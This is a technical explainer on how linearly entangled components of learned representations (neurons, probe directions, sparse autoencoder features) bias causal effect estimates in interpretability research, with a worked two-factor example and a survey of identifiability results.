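# Linear entanglement of learned features and the bias it causes in estimates of causal effects

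## Factors, components and linear mixing

In machine learning, the internal numbers that a trained model computes for an input are linearly entangled when together they preserve every variable behind the data, but some of them are each a weighted sum of several variables. This does not make the model's predictions worse. But if someone names one of these mixed numbers "tumour size" or "politeness" and estimates its causes or effects, the name is wrong and the estimate is for the weighted sum, not the named variable.

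Factors are the variables underlying the data, written z_1, z_2 and so on. *Who Guards the Guardians?* (Joshi, Saulus and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an electrical circuit, where the factors include ambient temperature, resistance, current and voltage, but a model receives only the readings of an ammeter, a thermometer and other sensors. The learned representation, ẑ, is the vector of numbers that the model computes from these readings. A component is one coordinate of ẑ, and can be a single neuron or the value along a direction that a researcher has chosen.

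### Reading and changing components

A linear probe is a weighted sum of components, with weights fitted to predict a labelled property, such as whether a language model will refuse a request. Steering means changing a component while the model runs and watching the output. Ablation means removing a component's contribution, often by setting it to zero.

Probing and steering are used to estimate different quantities, or estimands. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues illustrate the difference with refusal in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026). A probe measures whether refusal can be predicted from a layer's activations. It may succeed even if the layer has no influence on refusal, since a concept encoded in earlier layers could affect both the activations and refusal. To measure influence, researchers overwrite the layer with chosen values and rerun the rest of the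 model.

Many of the components that researchers now study come from sparse autoencoders (SAEs), separate networks that rewrite a model's representation as a sum of a few active features from a large learned dictionary. An SAE's encoder turns the model's activations a into feature values σ(W_enc a + b_enc), where σ is a nonlinear function, and its decoder multiplies those values by a second matrix to rebuild a. A penalty during training keeps most of the values at zero. *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments* (Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues, 2026) uses dictionaries of roughly 16,000 and 131,000 features on language models of seven to nine billion parameters. The training objective rewards only accurate reconstruction from few active features, so it does not ensure that each feature matches one human concept, as researchers hope.

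The causal quantity most studies want is the average treatment effect, the mean difference in an outcome between a world where everyone receives a treatment and a world where nobody does. Mencattini, Cadei and Locatello (2025), in *Exploratory Causal Inference in SAEnce*, write it as E[Y(T=1) − Y(T=0)], where Y(T=1) is the outcome a unit would have if treated. In the equivalent do-notation it is

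E[Y | do(T=1)] − E[Y | do(T=0)].

The do operator marks a value that somebody imposes rather than one that merely occurs. When the treatment is randomly assigned, the difference between group averages is an unbiased estimate of the average treatment effect. For a continuous treatment, the corresponding effect is the average change in the outcome when someone raises the treatment by one unit.

The do-notation needs more care when applied to a component, because a component is a fixed function of the input and cannot change while the input and the model stay the same. Wang and Jordan (2022), in *Desiderata for Representation Learning*, resolve this by changing the input. If component ẑ_1 detects grass in a photograph, do(ẑ_1 = 1) means altering the pixels so that grass appears. In steering and ablation, researchers instead keep the input fixed and overwrite the component's value inside the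 model. The two interventions are not guaranteed to give the same result.

### The mixing matrix

When each component is a weighted sum of factors, one matrix describes the whole relation:

ẑ = Lz.

The entry in row i and column j of the mixing matrix L is the amount by which component i rises when factor j rises by one unit and the other factors are held fixed. Each row therefore shows how much every factor contributes to one component, and each column shows how one factor affects every component. Leakage is a component's response to a factor other than the one it mainly represents. For binary factors, Mencattini and colleagues define the counterpart of a column as the average difference in each SAE feature between one factor being switched on and switched off.

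In *Synergies between Disentanglement and Sparsity*, Lachapelle, Deleu and colleagues (2023) call a learned representation disentangled when, for every input, L = DP. Here P is a permutation matrix, which only reorders the factors, and D is a diagonal matrix with no zeros on its diagonal, which only rescales them. They call the representation linearly entangled when L is any other invertible matrix. Linear entanglement is hard to notice because multiplying ẑ by the inverse of L returns every factor exactly, so the representation has lost no information and only its axes are wrong.

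In the circuit of Joshi and colleagues, the representation (2T, −R, 0.5I, 3V) is disentangled because each coordinate is a multiple of a single quantity. The third, for example, is half the current. Multiplying the same four quantities by an invertible matrix with no zero entries gives a representation in which every coordinate mixes temperature, resistance, current and voltage. Some definitions also allow an added constant in each component, which is harmless here because it cancels in the difference between any two values of that component.

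Kanavati, Katsnith and Tsuneki (2023), in *σ-PCA*, classify the ways a linear method can fail to identify the original sources. They treat unknown order, sign and scale as trivial and unknown rotation as the worst, because a rotation forms new combinations of the sources. A wrong scale changes the units of an effect and a wrong order changes its label, and a researcher can correct either by looking at one component at a time. Undoing a combination requires several components at once and the right weights. *Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity Regularization* (2021) makes the same distinction. In that paper, two representations that differ by an invertible matrix are linearly equivalent, but that equivalence alone does not make either one disentangled.

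Whether a representation is entangled depends on the list of factors it is compared with. Lachapelle and colleagues acknowledge that the ground-truth representation depends on the task and on what the practitioner counts as interpretable. For pure description, the choice of list is largely a matter of naming, and a representation can be made disentangled by declaring its blends to be the true factors. In the circuit, voltage is current times resistance, and a list that includes voltage is no more correct than one that doesn't. Causal questions limit this freedom. If a doctor can change one variable without changing another, or if an outcome depends on one and not the other, then an estimate that combines the two is for the wrong intervention, whatever the blend is called.

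### The running example

Take two independent factors, z_1 and z_2, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The outcome is y = 2z_1. Raising z_1 by one unit raises y by 2, and changing z_2 does nothing to y. The model has learned a representation with the mixing matrix

L = [[1, 0.5], [0.5, 1]],

so its two components are

ẑ_1 = z_1 + 0.5z_2
ẑ_2 = 0.5z_1 + z_2.

Each component mainly represents one factor but also includes half a unit of the other. The determinant of L is 1 − 0.25 = 0.75, so L is invertible. L has nonzero entries both on and off the diagonal, so it cannot equal any product DP. The representation is therefore linearly entangled.

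Now predict y from the components. The first row of the inverse of L gives z_1 = 1.333ẑ_1 − 0.667ẑ_2, and doubling it gives the predictor 2.667ẑ_1 − 1.333ẑ_2. Written out in terms of the factors (with the rounded weights standing for 8/3 and 4/3):

2.667(z_1 + 0.5z_2) − 1.333(0.5z_1 + z_2)
= (2.667 − 0.667)z_1 + (1.333 − 1.333)z_2
= 2z_1.

The z_2 terms cancel, so the prediction equals y for every input. A linear probe trained on either these two components or the factors themselves would reach zero error, so the two representations would be indistinguishable by any accuracy score.

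This mixing can mislead anyone who interprets single components or draws causal conclusions from them. No factor in the example lowers the outcome, because z_1 raises y and z_2 has no effect. Yet the predictor puts a weight of −1.333 on ẑ_2, which could be mistaken for evidence that the second variable lowers y. Setting a component to a chosen value is also ambiguous. The inputs with z = (1, 0) and z = (0, 2) both have ẑ_1 = 1, but y is 2 for the first and 0 for the second, so setting ẑ_1 to 1 does not determine y unless we also specify which factors change. Researchers already manipulate and compare single features. Feldman and colleagues steer single SAE features to find out which aspects of a comment at a town council meeting make people judge it civil, and they warn that such steering is rarely "surgical". Mencattini and colleagues scan thousands of features for differences between the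 treated and control arms of a trial. In both designs, a component that mixes factors can lead researchers to attribute a result to one concept when it is due to another.

### Mixing and correlation

Mixing is different from correlation between factors, though people often confuse the two. Correlation means that two factors tend to rise and fall together in the data, while mixing describes which factors enter which of the model's components. Either can occur without the other. Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2020), in *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data*, use the example of foot length and body height, which are strongly correlated across people. A representation can still give each its own component, and the two components will then be correlated too. Or a model may encode a single "size" component that combines them. Their paper shows that a common family of generative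 models, which assumes independent components, fits correlated data best when it entangles the correlated factors. This bias comes from the training objective, and a disentangled representation of correlated factors is still possible. Wang and Jordan likewise allow the features in a disentangled representation to be correlated, requiring only that none of them causes another.

In the running example, by contrast, the factors are independent and the components are mixed. Each component has variance 1 + 0.25 = 1.25 and their covariance is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so their correlation is 0.8. The factors can be independent or correlated, and the matrix can mix them or not, which gives four cases.

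| Correlation between the two components | Factors independent | Factors correlated at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Disentangled (L is the identity) | 0 | 0.8 |
| Linearly entangled (L of the running example) | 0.8 | 0.98 |

A correlation of 0.8 between components can come from a faithful representation of correlated factors or a mixed representation of independent ones. If the factors are also normally distributed, the components have the same joint distribution in both cases, apart from their scale. Uncorrelated components can also be mixed. Rotating two independent factors of equal variance by 45 degrees gives the components (z_1 + z_2)/√2 and (z_2 − z_1)/√2, which are uncorrelated even though each blends the two factors equally.

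### Superposition and nonlinear mixing

Superposition is a separate condition. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a network representing more features than it has dimensions. Features here correspond to factors, and with more factors than components, L has more columns than rows and therefore no inverse. The paper's smallest case stores two features in one number, h = f_1 − f_2, where each feature is 1 with a small probability p and otherwise 0. The best linear decoder recovers half the variance of each feature, however rare the features are. A nonlinear decoder that assigns positive values of h to f_1 and negative values to f_2 fails only when both features are active. At p = 0.05 it recovers about 95% of the variance. Linear entanglement never requires a nonlinear decoder, because a matrix can undo it completely.

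Linear mixing can meet the formal definition of superposition even when a layer has no more features than dimensions. Under the definition that Shi and colleagues adopt, features are in superposition if their directions are not perpendicular and some decoder can still recover them. The columns of L in the running example, (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1), are not perpendicular, and the inverse of L recovers both factors, so the example would count as superposition. Features that a linear decoder can recover are said to be in *linear superposition*, and *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) distinguishes them from features that need a nonlinear decoder. Shi and colleagues call the number of recoverable features per dimension the packing degree. A layer holds more features than its width only if this value is above 1, and in the running example it is 2/2 = 1.

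In the 45-degree rotation, the feature directions are perpendicular, so there is no superposition under any definition, yet both neurons respond to both features. *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (2025) likewise notes that polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated features, persist whenever perpendicular feature directions do not line up with the neurons. Researchers still use "superposition" loosely. Mencattini and colleagues, for instance, apply it to any SAE that is not perfectly disentangled.

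Both conditions can affect the same model. An SAE also has far more features than the layer it reads has dimensions, so L is no longer square. Joshi and colleagues handle this by asking whether some subset of the components, as many as there are factors to recover, has the required relation to those factors, and they ignore the rest.

Mixing is nonlinear when several factors enter a component in a way that no weighted sum, and therefore no matrix L, can express. If a component equals z_1 times z_2, for example, its response to z_1 depends on the value of z_2, so no single matrix entry can represent it. A component equal to the cube of the resistance is not mixed, because it depends only on the resistance, and Lachapelle and colleagues note that weaker definitions of disentanglement accept such components. Undoing nonlinear mixing means finding an unknown function, whereas in the linear case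 the unknown is a table of numbers, four of them in the running example.

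## Why accurate prediction leaves the components mixed

The usual training objectives guarantee little about any single component. They reward accurate predictions, and most models predict from a weighted sum of the components, whose weights can undo any linear mixing. A researcher should therefore check what a model's objective guarantees about a component before using it alone to estimate an effect.

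### Mixing and the last layer

A model's last layer multiplies the representation ẑ by a weight matrix W. In regression, Wẑ is the predicted value, and in classification it is a list of scores that determine the class probabilities. Maximum likelihood training picks the W that makes the observed labels most probable. Lachapelle and colleagues show that this training leads to the same predictions from the factors z as from the mixed components Lz if the matrix L is invertible.

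1. A last layer W on the mixed components outputs WLz. A last layer WL on the factors outputs the same thing.
2. Because L has an inverse, the exchange also works backwards. A last layer V on the factors has the same output as VL⁻¹ on the mixed components, so any prediction rule available with one representation is available with the other.
3. The likelihood depends on the representation only through the last layer's output, so the highest attainable likelihood is the same in both cases. If V is the single best last layer for the factors, VL⁻¹ is the single best one for the mixed components, and both output Vz.

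In the running example, V is (2, 0) and VL⁻¹ is (2.667, −1.333), the weights worked out earlier. The argument does not depend on the amount of data, so a larger dataset does not reveal the mixing. In *Learning Interpretable Concepts*, Rajendran, Buchholz and colleagues (2024) note the same freedom for concepts defined as directions. Applying an invertible matrix to the representation and its inverse transpose to the direction leaves every reading unchanged.

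The steps fail once something restricts the last layer. Suppose the last layer in the running example can use only one component. Given the factors, it uses z_1 and predicts y perfectly. Given the mixed components, its best prediction is 1.6ẑ_1, which explains 80% of the variance of y. Lachapelle and colleagues found a similar gap in a simulation that compared two penalties on the last layer, one that pushes weights to exactly zero and one that only shrinks them. The disentangled representation with the first penalty predicted best when 5% of the factors mattered and there were very few samples. As the number of samples grew, all combinations of representation and penalty performed about equally well. Accuracy can therefore be used to detect mixing, but only under a sparsity penalty, on a sparse task and with little data.

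### Comparing two trained models

So far, linear mixing is something that training permits. Training might also permit worse, such as nonlinear mixing. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, limit how far two trained models can differ, for a large family of models that compute probabilities with a softmax:

p(y | x) = exp(w_y · ẑ(x)) / Σ exp(w_y′ · ẑ(x)).

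Here ẑ(x) is the representation of input x, with M components, and each output y has a vector w_y of the same length. The sum runs over all candidate outputs y′. In an image classifier, ẑ(x) is the layer before the class scores, and w_y holds the last layer's weights for class y. In an autoregressive language model, x is the text so far, and w_y is a learned vector for the possible next token y. A contrastive learner must pick the true match for an input from a set that includes decoys, and a second function computes w_y from each candidate.

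Now take two such models that give identical probabilities for every input. Dividing the probability of output a by that of output b cancels the sum in the denominator, and taking logarithms removes the exponentials. Writing the second model with primes,

(w_a − w_b) · ẑ(x) = (w′_a − w′_b) · ẑ′(x).

This is one linear equation connecting the two representations. To pin down all M components we need M such equations, from M pairs of outputs. Let the matrix G have the M differences w_a − w_b as its columns, and let G′ hold the corresponding differences for the second model. Then Gᵀẑ(x) = G′ᵀẑ′(x), and if both matrices are invertible,

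ẑ′(x) = (G′ᵀ)⁻¹Gᵀ ẑ(x).

A classifier or a language model uses the same pairs of outputs for every input, so this matrix doesn't change with the input. Together, the theorem and the invariance of the likelihood imply that if the network is flexible enough, the features of two equally good models can differ by any invertible matrix, but in no other way.

Roeder and colleagues call the requirement that G and G′ be invertible the diversity condition. A classifier with K classes has at most K − 1 independent differences, so it needs at least M + 1 classes to meet the condition. ImageNet, the standard image classification dataset, has 1,000 classes. That is enough for the vision transformer ViT-B/16, which has 768 components before its last layer, but too few for ResNet-50, which has 2,048. In ResNet-50, some directions of the representation have no effect on the differences between class scores,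 and the theorem does not constrain them. Language models easily have enough classes. The smallest GPT-2, for example, has 768 components and about 50,000 tokens. Roeder and colleagues argue that randomly initialised vectors are independent with probability one. For a trained model, a researcher can check independence by computing the rank of the matrix of differences.

The other demanding condition is that the probabilities be identical, which real training runs never quite achieve. Roeder and colleagues trained a word-embedding model twice on a large text corpus, with only two components so that the results could be plotted. The plots looked different, but a linear map fitted afterwards brought one close to the other. But Beatrix Nielsen and co-workers showed in 2025 that two language models can have a small Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of the gap between probability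 distributions) between their predictions and still have representations that no linear map brings close together.

### From a second model to the true factors

Two models can agree with each other up to a matrix without either being a linear function of the factors. Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need to Invert the Data Generating Process*, make this criticism of Roeder and colleagues' result and prove a theorem about the factors themselves. It needs assumptions about where the data come from:

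- The factors z form a point on the unit sphere in d dimensions. Each class c has its own point v_c on the sphere, and the factors of its members follow a von Mises–Fisher distribution, with density proportional to exp(κ v_c · z). They cluster around v_c equally tightly in all directions, and κ sets how tightly.
- All classes are equally common, and there are at least d + 1 of them, whose points v_c do not all lie in one hyperplane.
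- A continuous function turns the factors into the input, and no two settings of the factors produce the same input.
- The network has a continuous encoder with d components and a linear classifier on top, and training reaches the global minimum of the cross-entropy loss, the negative log-likelihood of the class labels.

At that minimum, the predicted class probabilities equal the true ones. Under the assumed distribution, the log-ratio of the true probabilities of classes a and b is κ(v_a − v_b) · z. Setting this equal to the model's log-ratio gives Roeder and colleagues' equation again, with the true data-generating process in place of the second model. The solution is ẑ = Lz for some invertible matrix L, and the theorem does not restrict L any further. The classes need not be meaningful. In one variant, every training example is its own class and the network scales each representation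 to length one. L must then be a rotation or reflection, which still allows the 45-degree rotation described earlier.

The assumptions are restrictive. On a unit sphere the squares of the factors add up to one, so the factors cannot be independent as they are in the running example. Reizinger and colleagues point out that the theorem excludes unbalanced classes and that an object's orientation does not fit the geometry. Even when the data met every assumption, training did not always reach the predicted result. With 100 classes and five factors, a linear map from the learned representation explained 99.8% of the variance in the true factors. It explained 82.1% with 20 factors, and 65.5% with five factors but much tighter classes. On ImageNet photographs, linear classifiers could predict most human-annotated attributes better than chance from the representations of two standard networks, although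 these attributes are only stand-ins for the true factors. All these scores are the same for every invertible L, so they are evidence of linearity but don't measure whether any single component is unmixed.

### Too few dimensions, or more than the labels need

In *Complete or Sparse*, Zhou and Klindt (2026) drop the assumption that the factors lie on a sphere. They assume that the true class probabilities are a softmax of W\*z for some fixed matrix W\*, so the log-odds between any two classes are a weighted sum of the factors. The factors can then have almost any distribution. The other assumptions resemble those of Reizinger and colleagues: a continuous and invertible function from factors to inputs, a continuous encoder, a linear last layer, and a global minimum of the loss.

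What matters is how the number of components, m, compares with the rank of W\*, after subtracting the average row. This rank, n′, is the number of independent combinations of factors that the labels depend on. If m is at least n′, every optimal encoder has the form

ẑ = Az + ν(z),

where A is a matrix of rank n′ and the last layer gives ν(z) zero weight. The part of the representation that affects the prediction is linear in the factors. The rest can be anything.

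That second term matters for anyone who studies single components. Suppose a model with two components learns to classify inputs whose log-odds are 2z_1. The labels depend on one factor, so n′ = 1. The mixed components of the running example solve this task with the weights 2.667 and −1.333. So do

ẑ_1 = z_1 + 0.5z_2 + z_2²
ẑ_2 = 0.5z_1 + z_2 + 2z_2²,

because the squared terms cancel in the weighted sum. Both components are now nonlinear in z_2, and the predictions are still perfect. A model trained on these labels could equally well have dropped z_2 altogether. The linear form ẑ = Lz for all the factors is therefore safe to assume only when the training labels depend on all of them.

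If m is smaller than n′, the optimal encoder is generally nonlinear. A linear encoder with too few components has to ignore some direction in the space of factors, so its predictions stay constant along that direction while the true probabilities change. A nonlinear encoder with the same number of components can capture some of that change and so reach a lower loss. Zhou and Klindt tested this with n′ = 8, comparing linear encoders with small neural networks. With two, four or six components, the neural networks came closer to the true probabilities. With eight or ten, both kinds of encoder came very close to them. No mixing matrix exists when m is smaller than n′. Whether this is true of a language model is uncertain, because nobody has a complete list of the factors that influence the next word in a text, so n′ is unknown.

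Like entanglement, linearity depends on which factors are chosen. For example, an encoder that is linear in the cube of a circuit's resistance is nonlinear in the resistance itself.

### Intermediate layers

These theorems concern the layer just before the output, but researchers often probe and steer earlier ones. Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning*, extend the comparison between training runs to those layers. They call the part of the network from the chosen layer to the output the decoder. Their theorem requires every optimal run to compute the same function from input to output. The decoder must be smooth and one-to-one, and it may stretch or shrink small distances by a factor of at most 1 + δ. The representations must also fill a convex region.

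Under these conditions, the intermediate representations from two runs are nearly the same up to a rigid transformation, which can rotate, reflect and shift the space but cannot stretch it. Applying the first run's decoder and then the inverse of the second run's decoder maps the first representation to the second. Each step nearly preserves distances, so the combined map does too. A map that nearly preserves all distances is close to one that preserves them exactly, and on such a region only rigid transformations preserve them exactly.

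The theorem bounds the remaining error at c√(2δ + δ²) times the diameter of the representation, where δ is the largest fraction by which the decoder distorts distances and c depends on the number of components. For three components, c is about 18.8, so a distortion of up to 1% gives a bound of 2.7 diameters, which is too large to rule anything out. The bound falls below one diameter only if the distortion is under about 0.14%, and adding components does not reduce c. The theorem is more useful as a prediction that runs agree more closely when there is less distortion. Nelson and colleagues confirmed this prediction with pairs of autoencoders, networks that compress an input and rebuild it, trained on handwritten digits.

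The result is best supported for autoencoders, because the squared error they minimise has a single best output for each input. For classifiers and language models, Nelson and colleagues treat the layer before the last as the output. Roeder and colleagues' theorem fixes that layer only up to an invertible matrix, which can stretch the space, so the argument about preserved distances does not hold as stated. It would hold if the decoder extended to the class scores and the last layer's weights also nearly preserved distances. Without that condition on the weights, the intermediate layers of these models can also be stretched.

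### Do weight decay, optimisers and nonlinearities favour the right axes?

One objection is that real training involves more than a likelihood. Most networks use weight decay, which penalises large weights, and many use the optimiser Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight separately. Nonlinearities such as ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, act on one coordinate at a time. Any of these could favour some axes over others, and the favoured axes might line up with the factors.

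Weight decay alone does not favour the unmixed factors over a rotated version of them, because its standard form penalises the sum of squared weights, which a rotation leaves unchanged. In the running example, the last layer has weights (2, 0) with the unmixed factors and (1.41, −1.41) after the 45-degree rotation, and the squares add up to 4 in both cases. The same holds for the weights that produce the components. Weight decay can still limit how far a representation is stretched. A penalty on absolute values could distinguish between rotations, since these values add up to 2 for the factors and 2.83 after the rotation, and some methods for separating factors use such differences.

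A ReLU breaks the symmetry because it cannot output the negative values that most rotations produce, but the components can still be mixed. The matrix L of the running example has only positive entries, so if the factors are never negative, neither are the mixed components, and they pass through a ReLU unchanged. Zhou and Klindt prove that adding a preference for small activations separates the factors. Mixing two non-negative factors in one neuron adds a positive cross-term to its average squared activation, and the total is lowest when each neuron responds to a single factor. The proof assumes exactly as many neurons as factors, non-negative factors with independent exponential distributions within each class, and further conditions on the classes and on the overall scale of the activations.

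The preference appeared in their experiments, but its strength depended on the settings. They trained ReLU encoders on five such factors for a million steps and scored them by the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), the average correlation between each factor and the component matched to it. Without weight decay, 3 of 10 runs reached 0.90. As weight decay increased, the count rose to 7, 9 and then 10, with a median final score of 0.987 at the strongest setting. The 0.90 threshold is lenient, since the components of the running example would score 0.89, but the median is well above it. The effect weakened quickly when the factors could be negative. Flipping the sign of each factor with a probability of 10% lowered the average score to 0.77, and a probability of 50% lowered it to 0.05.

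Zhou and Klindt used Adam throughout. Without weight decay, their encoders with a linear output stayed mixed, so Adam alone did not align the axes. With strong weight decay, a linear output also reached 0.968. Rotation changes neither the likelihood nor a squared penalty, so something else must have selected the axes. Adam's separate step sizes are the most likely cause, but these experiments do not isolate their effect.

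The evidence for large models is mixed. Nelson and colleagues compared separately trained copies of the same network, measuring how far apart the representations remained after the best alignment, as a fraction of their diameter. For two copies of the language model Pythia-160M, the error was 0.219 when the alignment could only reorder components and 0.131 when it could be any linear map. For two copies of the image classifier ResNet-18, the errors were 0.382 and 0.175. A linear map always fits at least as well as a reordering, but gaps this large suggest that the axes differ between training runs. However, Zhou and Klindt found that neurons with higher interpretability scores tend to have a closer single-neuron match in other networks. This held for all twelve ordered pairs of four image models, and more weakly for language models. Some neurons may therefore line up with shared factors even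 though the representation as a whole does not, so how a large model was trained is not enough reason to treat a given component as one factor.

The table lists what each set-up fixes when its conditions hold exactly.

| Training set-up | What is fixed | What stays free |
|---|---|---|
| Last layer fitted by maximum likelihood (Lachapelle and colleagues) | The predictions | Any invertible mixing of the components |
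| Softmax model with diverse outputs (Roeder and colleagues) | The final representation, relative to another run with equal predictions | An invertible matrix, and the relation to the true factors |
| Classifier on spherical, evenly clustered factors (Reizinger and colleagues) | A linear relation to the true factors | The mixing matrix L |
| Log-odds linear in the factors, enough components (Zhou and Klindt) | Linearity of the part that the last layer uses | The mixing matrix, and everything the last layer ignores |
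| The same, with too few components (Zhou and Klindt) | No linear relation in general | The form of the nonlinear mixing |
| Intermediate layer, identical outputs, decoder that nearly preserves distances (Nelson and colleagues) | Approximate distances between representations | Rotation, reflection and shift |
| Non-negative factors, equal number of neurons, smallest activations (Zhou and Klindt) | One factor per neuron | Order and positive scale |

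## How mixing biases each kind of effect estimate

The same mixing matrix produces different errors depending on whether a researcher uses the component as the outcome of a treatment, a predictor or cause of something else, the target of steering, or a control for confounding. Mixing is sometimes harmless when the component is used as a control. Once the researcher has stated exactly which quantity to estimate, the bias in each case follows from L in a few lines of algebra.

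### Naming the estimand

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues use the causal ladder, computer scientist Judea Pearl's ranking of questions, to contrast probing for refusal with overwriting a layer. Probing supports an associational claim, and overwriting supports an interventional one. A counterfactual claim is about one observed run. For example, a researcher might claim that the model would have refused a harmful prompt it answered if a component had been different. Evidence for one kind of claim does not support the next kind up the ladder. To support a counterfactual, a researcher must infer from the run whatever else shaped the output, hold that fixed, change the component and recompute. Activation patching, which copies a component's value from one run into another, only changes the component.

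Researchers often word their claims more strongly than their methods allow. Joshi and colleagues had language models rate 185 claims from 50 interpretability papers, and 53.5% could be read as stronger than the evidence behind them. In a typical case, researchers train a probe and conclude that the model "encodes" a concept. The figure is rough, because the raters agreed with one another only moderately and a more lenient coding of conventional phrases lowers it to 47%. It measures how readers could take the wording, not whether the findings are wrong.

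Moving up the ladder does not remove mixing. Even a perfect experiment on a component is an experiment on a blend, so it can measure the effect of the wrong variable. McCormick (2026) gives the relevant test in *Prioritize Identifying Structure, Not Complex Models, for Scientific Discovery*: the data identify the answer to a question only if every mechanism compatible with the data and the stated assumptions gives the same answer.

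The running example fails this test when a researcher sees only the components and y. In the true account, independent factors pass through L and y = 2z_1. In a rival account, the components are themselves the factors, with a correlation of 0.8, and y = 2.667ẑ_1 − 1.333ẑ_2. Both accounts imply exactly the same data, but the effect of the second factor on y is 0 in the true account and −1.333 in the rival. McCormick proves that any rule for choosing a single answer in such a case is wrong with probability at least one half under one of the accounts, however large the sample.

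A different kind of data helps, as McCormick illustrates with Gregor Mendel's peas. When certain hybrids are crossed with each other, Mendel's laws predict four types of offspring in the ratio 9:3:3:1. A rule that ignores the parents and flips two weighted coins predicts the same ratio, so more offspring of the same cross cannot separate the two rules. Crossing a hybrid with a plant that has both recessive traits can, because Mendel's laws then predict equal numbers of all four types, while the coin rule still predicts 9:3:3:1.

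The formulas below assume that the researcher wants an effect on, of or through a factor and has measured a component instead.

### A component as the outcome of a treatment

Suppose researchers assign a treatment T at random and want its effect on each factor. Write τ for the list of these effects, so that τ_1 is the average change in z_1. Averages pass straight through weighted sums, so the effects on the components are

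E[ẑ | do(T=1)] − E[ẑ | do(T=0)] = Lτ.

If the researchers read the effect on component i as the effect on factor i, their bias is (L_ii − 1)τ_i, which is a scaling error, plus the sum of L_ijτ_j over all other factors j, which is leakage from those factors.

Suppose the treatment raises z_1 by one unit and leaves z_2 unchanged, so τ = (1, 0). The components then change by Lτ = (1, 0.5). The estimate for ẑ_1 is correct as an estimate for z_1, but reading ẑ_2 as z_2 would suggest that the treatment also raises z_2 by half a unit. Randomisation cannot prevent this error, because the treatment really does raise ẑ_2, through the half unit of z_1 that ẑ_2 contains. A larger trial only makes the spurious effect on z_2 more statistically significant.

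Leakage can also hide an effect. A treatment with τ = (1, −2) changes the components by (0, −1.5). The treatment raises z_1 by one unit, but the first component does not change because the fall in z_2 cancels that rise. In both cases, multiplying the changes in the two components by L⁻¹ recovers τ, but a researcher rarely knows L.

The same error occurs when a classifier replaces a human observer. *The Third Pillar of Causal Analysis?* (Yao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used videos from a randomised trial of whether exposure to a pathogen changes how ants groom one another. The researchers trained 2,400 classifiers to label video frames as grooming or not, and kept those with an accuracy above 80%. They then tested whether each classifier's labels still depended on the treatment after accounting for the true behaviour. If they did, the classifier was responding to something other than grooming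 that differed between the treated and untreated ants. These classifiers gave estimates of the treatment effect with a larger average error than the others (p = 0.0047), even though all of them were accurate.

### A component as a predictor or cause

Now let the components explain an outcome y. If y depends on the factors through Wz, where W holds the true coefficients, a regression on all the components together has the coefficients

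WL⁻¹.

This is Proposition 2.4 of Lachapelle and colleagues. It extends the earlier argument about the last layer to unlimited data, where the best weights on the factors are the true coefficients W. The best weights on the components are then WL⁻¹, if the best weights are unique.

In the running example W is (2, 0) and the regression gives (2.667, −1.333). A researcher who instead regresses y on one component at a time gets different numbers. With independent factors of variance 1, the slope for component i is

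Cov(ẑ_i, y) / Var(ẑ_i) = Σ_j L_ijW_j / Σ_j L_ij².

For ẑ_1 this is 2/1.25 = 1.6, and for ẑ_2 it is 1/1.25 = 0.8.

So ẑ_2 has a positive slope alone and a negative coefficient alongside ẑ_1, even though z_2 has no effect on y. Both regressions are computed correctly. Alone, ẑ_2 predicts y because it includes half a unit of z_1. In the joint regression, its negative weight cancels the z_2 inside ẑ_1. Correlation between the factors changes the separate slopes but not the joint coefficients. At a correlation of 0.8, the slopes are 1.37 and 1.27, so the two components look almost equally important.

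Researchers often go by which coefficients are zero rather than by their size, and mixing breaks this too. Lachapelle and colleagues point out that L⁻¹ can destroy the zeros in W. The damage can reach components that contain nothing relevant. Take three factors in a chain, with y = 2z_1 again:

ẑ_1 = z_1 + 0.5z_2
ẑ_2 = 0.5z_1 + z_2 + 0.5z_3
ẑ_3 = 0.5z_2 + z_3.

The joint coefficients are (3, −2, 1). The third component contains no z_1, but its coefficient is 1 because it cancels the z_3 in ẑ_2. A researcher who keeps every component with a nonzero coefficient would conclude that all three factors matter.

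If nothing outside the model confounds the relation, each coefficient is the causal effect of a real but odd change in the factors. The coefficient on ẑ_2 is the change in y when ẑ_2 rises by one unit and ẑ_1 stays the same. The only change in the factors that does this lowers z_1 by 0.667 and raises z_2 by 1.333. Since y depends only on z_1, it falls by 1.333.

When researchers suspect confounding, some use an instrument, a variable that shifts the treatment and has no other connection to the outcome. They estimate the effect by dividing the instrument's covariance with the outcome by its covariance with the treatment. If the treatment is a mixed component, the estimate depends on which factors the instrument moves. If the instrument moves z_1 by a and z_2 by b, using ẑ_1 as the treatment gives an estimate of 2a/(a + 0.5b). This is 2 if the instrument moves only z_1, 1.33 if it moves both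 equally, and 0 if it moves only z_2. Using ẑ_2 with an instrument that moves only z_1 gives 4, twice the largest effect of any factor.

*Learning Treatment Representations for Downstream Instrumental Variable Regression* (2025) treats the bias from mixing as omitted-variable bias. When a learned representation replaces a complex treatment, it must capture all of the instrument's effect on that treatment. A single mixed component rarely does so, because the instrument usually changes the factors in proportions that the component alone cannot capture.

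### Steering a component

Suppose a researcher steers by adding a vector δ to the components. As far as the rest of the model is concerned, this is the same as moving the factors by

L⁻¹δ.

Adding 1 to ẑ_1 means δ = (1, 0), which moves the factors by (1.333, −0.667). Steering leaves ẑ_2 unchanged, but raising z_1 alone would raise ẑ_2, so z_2 must fall to compensate. If the model predicts y perfectly, its output rises by 2.667, while raising z_1 by one unit would raise it by 2.

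The most common mistake is to credit the effect of steering ẑ_2 to z_2. Adding 1 to ẑ_2 lowers the model's output by 1.333. This effect is real and reproducible, because the last layer has a negative weight on ẑ_2, and a researcher can use this component to lower the output. But the intervention changes (z_1, z_2) by (−0.667, 1.333), and the fall in z_1 accounts for the whole effect. The rise in z_2 contributes nothing, so the claim that z_2 lowers the output is false of both the world and the model.

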